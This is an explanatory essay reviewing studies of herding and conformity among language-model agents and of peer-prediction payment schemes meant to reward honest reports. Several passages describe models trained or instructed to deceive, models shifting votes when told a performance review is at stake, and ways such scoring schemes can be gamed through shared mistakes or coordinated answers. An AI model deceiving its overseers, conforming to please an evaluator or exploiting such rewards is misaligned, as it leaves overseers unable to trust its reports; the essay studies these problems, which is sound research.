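### Forty-eight unfamiliar songs

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts published Music Lab, an experiment in which visitors to a website listened to unknown songs and downloaded the ones they liked. The researchers split some of the visitors into eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors in the same world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds.

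In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, which the models knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and said whether it would recommend each one. For every model, 1,440 agents did this independently. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents each, the agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In half of these worlds the titles appeared in random order (weak influence), and in the other half the most recommended songs came first (strong influence).

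Hashemi and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how much the songs' shares of recommendations in an influenced world differed from those in the independent world. Unpredictability is the average gap between a song's shares in two worlds run under identical conditions.

Both measures rose for every model when agents could see the counts. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models that don't reason before answering diverged 2.4 to 3.2 times as far as reasoning models and were more than twice as unpredictable as people. More capable models herded less. The rank correlation between a general capability index and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weak-influence correlation fell just short of statistical significance.

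The comparison with people is loose, and Hashemi and colleagues treat it as a qualitative benchmark. People heard the songs, chose how many to sample and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics, sampled exactly four and made recommendations. The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Even without influence, the models' recommendations were more concentrated on a few songs than people's downloads were, so more of the songs probably had tiny independent shares. Divergence rises sharply when a song grows from a tiny share. A song that ends up with 5 percent of recommendations adds 0.20 to the divergence if its independent share was 0.1 percent, but only 0.05 if it was 2 percent.

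A simpler measure is the correlation between songs' shares with and without influence. On this measure, reasoning models stayed at least as close to their independent judgments as people did.

| | Correlation with independent shares (weak / strong influence) | Correlation between first 30 agents and later ones (weak / strong influence) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.32 / 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
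| Other models | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.87 / 0.93 |

Gemma 3 4B, the weakest model, produced an extreme cascade under strong influence. The choices of its first 30 agents predicted later popularity almost perfectly (correlation 0.998), while the songs' independent appeal hardly predicted it (0.118). People tended to recover from a bad start, with popularity moving closer to independent appeal between the first and second halves of the experiment in 15 of the 16 human worlds. Among the models, popularity did not move consistently in either direction, although the more capable ones had strayed less from independent appeal.

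Following the counts isn't necessarily herding in the strict sense, because an agent that has seen only titles can reasonably open songs that earlier readers liked. But the counts are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from copies of one model, and they don't show how many agents read a song and declined to recommend it, so a song with no recommendations may have had no readers. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents open 12 songs instead of four, divergence and unpredictability fell.

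A developer may be able to predict such cascades without simulating a population of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post given how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. These measurements were enough to predict whether a post would spread through a simulated network.

### Traders who ignore the crowd

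An experiment at the Federal Reserve gave nearly the opposite result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) had four language models play a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had earlier run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Eight traders take turns. Each sees the price and the earlier trades, and says what she would do after a good private signal and after a bad one. The signal is right 70 percent of the time.

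In one version, the price fully reflects every trade, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the other, the price-setter thinks there is probably no news to trade on, so the price moves slowly and copying earlier traders can be profitable. The table shows the share of decisions of each kind. The breakdown of the professionals' trades comes from a later version of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026).

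| | People, price adjusts fully | AI, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | AI, price adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one signal, doesn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Trades with the majority whatever the signal | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trades against the majority whatever the signal | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |
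| Other | 21% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The models never followed the crowd, and the professionals rarely did. Most of the difference in the first row comes from other behaviour, such as professionals declining to trade on either signal.

The models' independence was also partly a mistake. In one round with the slow price, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received a bad signal, calculated that the asset was worth 30, and sold. Its calculation started from even odds, as if nobody had traded. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 on average despite the bad signal, so it should have bought. Like Claire in the informational cascade, a trader who buys here is acting on her honest estimate.

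With the slow price, copying would have been the best choice in 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never copied in those cases. Professionals copied in about one in ten such cases. When Hansen and Lee told the models each time copying was optimal, the models copied in more than half of those cases, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency.

### Why the two experiments disagree

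The traders had usable evidence of their own. The prompt gave the signal's reliability and included a question about each colour in turn, and a model could convert the signal into a value with one multiplication. An agent choosing among 48 song titles had very little evidence to weigh against the counts. Buyers in a market also push up the price of whatever is popular, while recommending a popular song has no equivalent drawback.

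The studies also measured different things. Hansen and Lee counted individual decisions over eight turns, while Hashemi and colleagues looked at whole populations after 720 turns, by which time a slight lean towards popular songs could have grown into a large one. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because the traders still didn't herd when Hansen and Lee extended the slow-price game to 20 turns. Capability doesn't explain it either, because the trading models were mostly weaker than the best song-rating models, so the trend among the song-raters would predict more herding from the traders.

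*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) also suggests that conformity depends on the task. The study gave models private and public evidence that sometimes cancelled out exactly, as Bob's hint and Angela's decision do in a cascade. When this happened, the models favoured their private evidence on a medical task but relied on it significantly less on a more uncertain legal task.

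Even the traders' arithmetic depended on the colours used for the signals. The original game used white for a good signal and blue for a bad one. When Hansen and Lee used red for good and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way on both signals every time, although the instructions defined the colours. The results are therefore weak evidence that AI traders would resist a crowd in a real market, where nobody states how reliable the information is.

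### Replaying human discussions

Agents that talk to one another can exchange reasons as well as answers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) draws on records of 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle, the Wason selection task. In this task, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule such as "every vowel has an even number on its back". Many people choose wrongly. For each participant, Shao created an agent that started with that person's pre-discussion answer. The agents were copies of a DeepSeek model, run in either an ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode.

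Between 24 and 57 percent of the 100 human groups reached full agreement, depending on how members who never spoke are counted. Among the 45 human groups where everyone took part, 51 percent reached full agreement, compared with 85 percent of the matching chat groups and 96 percent of the reasoning groups.

This table covers all 100 groups and scores people by the strictest method, so it understates how often they agreed.

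| | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

On the original puzzle, the reasoning groups agreed on the right answer far more often than people did, possibly because this famous puzzle appeared in the model's training data. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" while keeping the logic the same. The reasoning groups still agreed almost every time, but usually on a wrong answer. This shows that agreement among these agents is a poor guide to whether they are right. No human groups tried the reworded version, so the result doesn't show whether people would have done better.

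Shao also tested whether agents agreed because they influenced one another or because they were similar. When Shao hid the other agents' messages, agreement among chat agents fell from 87 to 31 percent, so most of it depended on seeing those messages. Among reasoning agents, it fell only from 100 to 91 percent. Most of those groups would have agreed without the messages, because copies of one model tend to reach the same answer wherever they start.

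### Repeated answers with and without a speaker

Other researchers adapt the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that Asch's participants went along with a unanimous majority about 32 percent of the time. The versions for language models usually list several invented participants who all give the same wrong answer.

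Such a prompt both introduces other people and repeats an answer. Hu and Qu (2026) separated the two in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They asked six small open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions from seven datasets. After each answer, they inserted six lines asserting one wrong option, then asked again. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer.

| Inserted text | Right answers abandoned |
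|---|---|
| A request to double-check, with no answer suggested | 10.3% |
| "The answer is B", with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the lines to people made the models slightly less likely to switch than repeating them without attribution did. Much of what looks like deference to peers is therefore a response to text in the prompt. The models didn't follow just any text, though, since the switch rate fell to 15.2 percent when the lines named an option that didn't exist. They seem to have treated the assertions as evidence, although six identical lines are weak evidence. When six lines asserted the right answer, the models corrected 63.1 percent of their mistakes, so they were about as easy to mislead as to correct.

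Stronger models are more selective about which answers they conform to. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but mainly to answers close to their own. More distant answers had a negligible effect, and ten other participants often had no more influence than five.

Making a model more stubborn can also make it reject correct answers from its peers. According to Hashemi and colleagues' review of earlier work, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) covered 23 models and found that most methods that helped them resist wrong peers also made them less willing to learn from right ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and willingness to learn on questions that a model could work out, but the trade-off remained on harder questions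 and on questions of fact.

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) asked models afterwards why they had followed the majority. It reports that Llama 3 70B sometimes did so even when aware of the right answer, which would be herding in the strict sense. Such explanations are weak evidence, however, because Hu and Qu found that models that changed their answers under pressure rarely mentioned the pressure when explaining themselves.

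### When the vote goes into a performance review

None of the experiments so far promised a model a reward for agreeing, so they show how models treat visible opinions but don't test for anything like career concerns. To do that, a researcher has to keep the opinions fixed and vary what the model stands to gain or lose.

Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, came closest to doing this. They told a model that it was at a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. They gave the model a private preference, such as apples, and told it that the colleagues it had asked all preferred bananas. In some prompts the ballot was secret, and in others it was public, with names attached. They added "This vote will be used in your performance review" to some public-ballot prompts, and in others they said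 that it would not be.

Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public, and five did so more often when the vote counted in the review than when it didn't. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot but reacted strongly to the review. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, never conformed. The larger Llama already conformed every time on a public ballot with no mention of a review, so the difference between its two review conditions must come from being told that the vote wouldn't count.

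Unlike in most studies of herding, the prompt states the model's private preference, so an outsider can see when its vote departs from that preference. The model could reasonably consider its colleagues' wishes when choosing fruit for a shared room, but those wishes were the same whether or not a review would follow, so they can't explain the difference in votes.

The experiment still falls short of showing reputational herding. The question has no right answer, so a model that goes along with its colleagues hides no evidence and misleads nobody. The models also aren't told what the reviewers value. They may have inferred that reviewers like agreement, or simply continued a familiar story about office life. Bito and colleagues also compared how the larger Llama's internal activity changed when the ballot was public and when its colleagues had inspected the room. The changes pointed in different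 directions in the model's earlier layers, which they take as a hint that the two kinds of conformity work differently inside the model. But the prompts contained different sentences, which could have caused the difference on their own.

Hansen and Lee also varied the stakes in the trading game, which rewarded profit. They told the models that the game's currency was worthless, or that each unit was worth a million pounds, but neither changed the models' trades much. Models told to act as professional traders making money for a firm didn't follow the crowd either. The result suggests that mentioning stakes isn't always enough to change what a model does, though a bigger reward for being right doesn't test whether a model will conform to please a judge.

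In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) rewarded agreement. Pairs of agents chose among meaningless labels, and the prompt showed each agent the points it had earned for matching its partners. When agents could also see their partners' recent labels, every group of identical, randomly paired agents reached full agreement at some point. When they saw only their points, none of the 45 groups agreed at the end, so the reward wasn't enough without labels to copy. Since every agent could earn points for matching, the experiment can't show how much agreement there would have been without that reward.

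No published experiment appears to have given a language model private evidence about a question with a right answer, shown it a consensus, and varied only how it expects to be judged. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 had learned about its grader, but they tested it on coding tasks with no consensus to follow. The coloured-ball experiment that Meloso and colleagues ran with people could be adapted for language models. Experimenters would tell a model that six in ten balls have a blue core and that this ball has an orange shell, which makes orange the honest forecast of its core. In half the prompts they would say that a formula will score the forecast against the core, and in the other half that a client will use the forecast to judge how good the model's information is. If the model said "blue" more often for the client, it would be herding to protect its reputation.

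## Payment schemes that reward information instead of agreement

A formula can score a forecast about a coloured ball because somebody eventually sees the core. But nobody sees the true quality of a restaurant or a grant proposal, and some forecasts' outcomes are known too late to pay anyone for them. In these cases, the organizer can only compare reports with each other. Economists and computer scientists have looked for payments that rely on this comparison and still make honest reporting the best strategy.

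### Why paying for matching answers fails

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people when they give the same answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) illustrate its flaw in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and it pleases 85 percent of buyers if its quality is high but 45 percent if it is low. A buyer then has a 65 percent chance overall of being pleased.

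Dana buys a product and is disappointed, which lowers the chance that its quality is high from 50 to 21 percent. Buyers are pleased 85 percent of the time when quality is high and 45 percent of the time when it is low, so the next buyer still has about a 54 percent chance of being pleased. If Dana is paid for matching the next review, she does better to write "good". Pleased buyers also write "good", so the reviews carry no information about quality.

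### Scoring the forecast that a report implies

In peer prediction, Miller and colleagues' remedy, Dana reports only what she experienced. The organizer uses her report to forecast the next buyer's review, then scores that forecast with a proper scoring rule. If she writes "bad", the organizer forecasts a 0.54 chance that the next review will be "good". If she writes "good", the forecast is 0.71. Dana believes the chance is 0.54, so she wants the organizer to forecast that. Her expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 if she is honest and 0.28 if she lies. She doesn't have to calculate any of this as long as she trusts the organizer to do it properly.

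The organizer can also make careful work worthwhile by scaling up all the payments by the same factor. Miller and colleagues suggest using lottery tickets to pay people who dislike risk. Paying in lottery tickets also keeps forecasters honest in contests.

The scheme works only if the organizer knows how common each quality is and how buyers' experiences depend on it. Dana has to share those beliefs and know nothing else that would help her predict the next review. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a grant panel who can guess how the computer scientists will see a proposal. She may misstate her own opinion to bring the organizer's forecast closer to that guess. They concede that no scoring rule can get the yes-man in Prendergast's model to reveal his own finding, because he also knows something about his boss's opinion. Their best answer is to ask separately about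 everything that might help predict the next report, such as how the proposal looks from each discipline.

Honest reporting is also only one of the equilibria. Suppose all buyers write "good" regardless of their experience. The organizer still forecasts a 0.71 chance that the next review is "good", and it always is, so everyone gets a Brier score of 0.08. Honest buyers average a worse 0.22, so agreeing pays better and takes no effort. A buyer who switched to "bad" alone would also score 0.22, so nobody has a reason to switch.

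Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for two people, one task and two possible answers. In that setting, any scheme that asks only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

### Answers that are more common than people predicted

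Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each person for an answer and also for a prediction of how many people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people collectively predicted:

score for an answer = log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

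The method works because people can infer something about other people's experience from their own. Disappointed buyers expect 46 percent of buyers to be disappointed, while pleased buyers expect only 29 percent. Dana therefore thinks that the crowd, which includes many pleased buyers, will underestimate how common disappointment is. She thinks there is a 79 percent chance that the quality is low, in which case 55 percent of buyers will write "bad", compared with a collective prediction of about 37 percent. Averaged over both possible qualities, her expected score is +0.15 for "bad" and −0.19 for "good", so she does best by answering honestly even though she expects to be in the minority.

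The organizer no longer has to know the odds, but the respondents still have to share beliefs about them. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, point out that the guarantee also requires a very large number of people to answer each question. A later version works with small groups, but its highest possible reward goes to groups whose members all blindly give the same answer. Shnayder and colleagues add that people are bad at reasoning about probabilities, which makes the predictions hard to collect.

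A related rule for combining answers picks the one that is more common than predicted, even if another answer has more votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* tried this rule on language models' answers and found it no better than an ordinary majority vote.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Dasgupta and Ghosh ask only for answers, but they use several tasks. Suppose Dana and Erik review one product in common and several others separately. They earn a point if they agree about the shared product and lose a point if Dana's review of a second product matches Erik's review of a third, since such a match is not evidence about either product. Neither knows in advance which reviews will be used for which comparison.

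When Dana is disappointed with a product, writing "bad" matches Erik's review of it 46 percent of the time and his review of an unrelated product 35 percent of the time, so she gains 0.11 on average. Writing "good" would match 54 percent and 65 percent of the time, so she would lose 0.11 on average. If both always write "good", their reviews match whether or not they are about the same product, so each scores zero.

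The table compares the four schemes in this example. Higher is better in every row, so the row for peer prediction shows one minus the Brier score.

| | Dana honestly writes "bad" | Dana writes "good" instead | Average if everyone is honest | Everyone always writes "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.46 | **0.54** | 0.63 | **1.00** |
| Peer prediction | **0.75** | 0.72 | 0.78 | **0.92** |
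| Truth serum (answers only) | **+0.15** | −0.19 | **+0.08** | 0 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | **+0.11** | −0.11 | **+0.08** | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that no equilibrium pays more than the one in which everyone works hard and reports honestly. They assume that each question has two possible answers, that the tasks look alike beforehand, and that anyone who makes an effort is right at least half the time.

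The scheme can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If one grader gives an essay two points out of five, another grader becomes more likely to give it two, but also more likely to give it three. Graders can then earn more by merging neighbouring grades, for instance by reporting a one whenever they think the essay deserves a one or a two. The scheme is safe only if each answer from one grader makes every different answer from another grader less likely. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given one another. This condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

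Their own scheme, Correlated Agreement, gives the point for any pair of answers that occur together more often than chance would predict, so a two and a three can count as agreement. The organizer must know which pairs these are or estimate them from many reports. No joint strategy then pays more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task pays strictly less. Some informed but dishonest strategies can still pay as much as honesty, such as everyone swapping "good" and "bad".

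Stronger guarantees need more data. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) considers payments that never favour distorted reports, no matter how people's evidence is related. With three or fewer pairs of reports, the only such payment that is right on average is one that is always zero.

Even a perfect correction for chance agreement leaves one way to cheat. Shnayder and colleagues note that people may earn more by coordinating on some other signal they all see than by reporting honestly. Suppose half the products come in blue boxes, and all buyers write "good" for blue boxes and "bad" for the rest. Two reviews of the same product always agree, while reviews of different products agree half the time. Each buyer therefore earns 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, about six times what honest reviews would earn.

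### Tests on language models

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024), an early application of these ideas to language models, scores a model's judgments by mutual information, a measure of how much one report tells us about another. In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) have a model judge whether answers share information instead of how good they are. When they manipulated answers to fool the evaluation, their method still ranked a good answer above a bad one 70 to 77 percent of the time, while other methods could fall close to 50 percent, the rate expected by chance.

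The largest set of experiments comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models, the participants, write free-form answers to the same question. Another model, the expert, which can be much smaller, calculates how probable it finds one participant's answer before and after reading the answer that is being scored:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer).

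An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what the others wrote. The second term removes credit for whatever the expert could have predicted anyway.

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and hid the correct answers from the scoring program. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers to make it deceive, then tried to reverse this with direct preference optimization on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

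However, three of the four participants were honest, so resemblance to the majority was already a good guide. Qiu and colleagues therefore varied the mix. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the four participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Small experts also did well in other tests with participants from different model families or equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The scores therefore seem to reflect more than resemblance to a majority.

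Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage of small experts to how little they know. A weak expert has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more than those of a capable expert, which can largely work out the answer alone. When the same model answered once honestly and once deceptively, the honest answer scored higher on 44 to 81 percent of questions, depending on which expert was paired with which participant.

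Detecting wrong answers proved harder than detecting deception. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with the best expert, which had half a billion parameters, and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A judge of that size, asked directly about quality, reached 0.24. Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low. The pattern was clearer in averages by subject, where the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, meaning that higher scores in general knowledge went with lower accuracy.

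### When the peers are copies of one model

All these schemes are meant to produce honest reports, but an honest report may still be false. If a model honestly states a misconception, a copy with the same misconception will confirm it. The theory allows for mistakes but mostly assumes that people make them independently, so the truth is the main link between their answers. A shared misconception also links the answers of copies of one model, with the same effect as the blue boxes.

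Using different models as peers would help only partly, since they share many mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Like a vote, a payment calculated from the same answers is a poor way to tell whether a popular answer is correct.

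Shared mistakes can also make honesty less profitable than conformity for a better-informed advisor. Suppose that yes and no are equally common answers to a set of questions, and that the copies all give the same answer to each question, which is right two times in three. A model that always has the right answer and reports it matches the copies on 67 percent of shared questions and 50 percent of unrelated ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, it earns 0.17 per question, but it would earn 0.50 by giving the copies' answer instead. A model trained on much the same text may well predict that answer, which puts it in the position of Prendergast's yes-man.

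Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately an equilibrium even when participants hold different background beliefs, provided that the pool is large and its members' beliefs are independent draws from the same population. Ten copies of one model, however, amount to a single draw. The proof also covers only one participant deviating at a time, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion as an open problem. Copies of one policy change together with every training update, so they can drift into a shared habit without any plan to collude. Subtracting chance agreement would remove the reward for giving the same answer to every question, which models can collapse into after majority-vote training, but it would still reward any shared mistake that varies with the question.

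In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) scores a model using only reruns of that model. In the simpler version, a program asks the model the same question twice. If the answers differ, the model loses a point. If they match, the program asks it randomly chosen questions until it gives that answer again, and the model scores the number of these extra questions minus one. A model that always says "yes" scores zero because it repeats its answer on the first extra question. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, a model that guesses at random averages zero, while one that always answers a given question the same way averages 1.

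A model that always gives the wrong answer to every question would also earn 1. By Robertson's theorem, the payment measures how much the answers reveal about which question the model received, and relabelling the answers doesn't change that. Used as a training reward, the payment would favour consistency whether or not the answers were right. If "yes" and "no" are still equally common overall, a model that gives its preferred answer to each question 80 percent of the time earns 0.36, and one that gives it 95 percent of the time earns 0.81.

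Checking some answers against the truth would help. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to check answers at random, but Dasgupta and Ghosh consider random checks very wasteful at the scale that good incentives require. They prove that honest effort is essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of also going to a trusted person who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. However, the proof assumes independent mistakes, which copies of the same AI advisor do not make.

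When the peers are copies, the reward for correct answers on checked questions must be much larger. In the yes-or-no example, the well-informed model gains a third of a point per question by imitating the copies. Suppose the developer checks 5 percent of the questions, pays for correct answers on those, and compares the rest with the copies' answers. By imitating the copies, the model loses the payment on a third of the checked questions, so honest answers earn more only if a correct answer on a checked question is worth more than 19 points. The model must also be unable to tell which questions the developer can check. That is hard to arrange if the checks cover only mathematics and the developer wants honest answers about matters of judgement.
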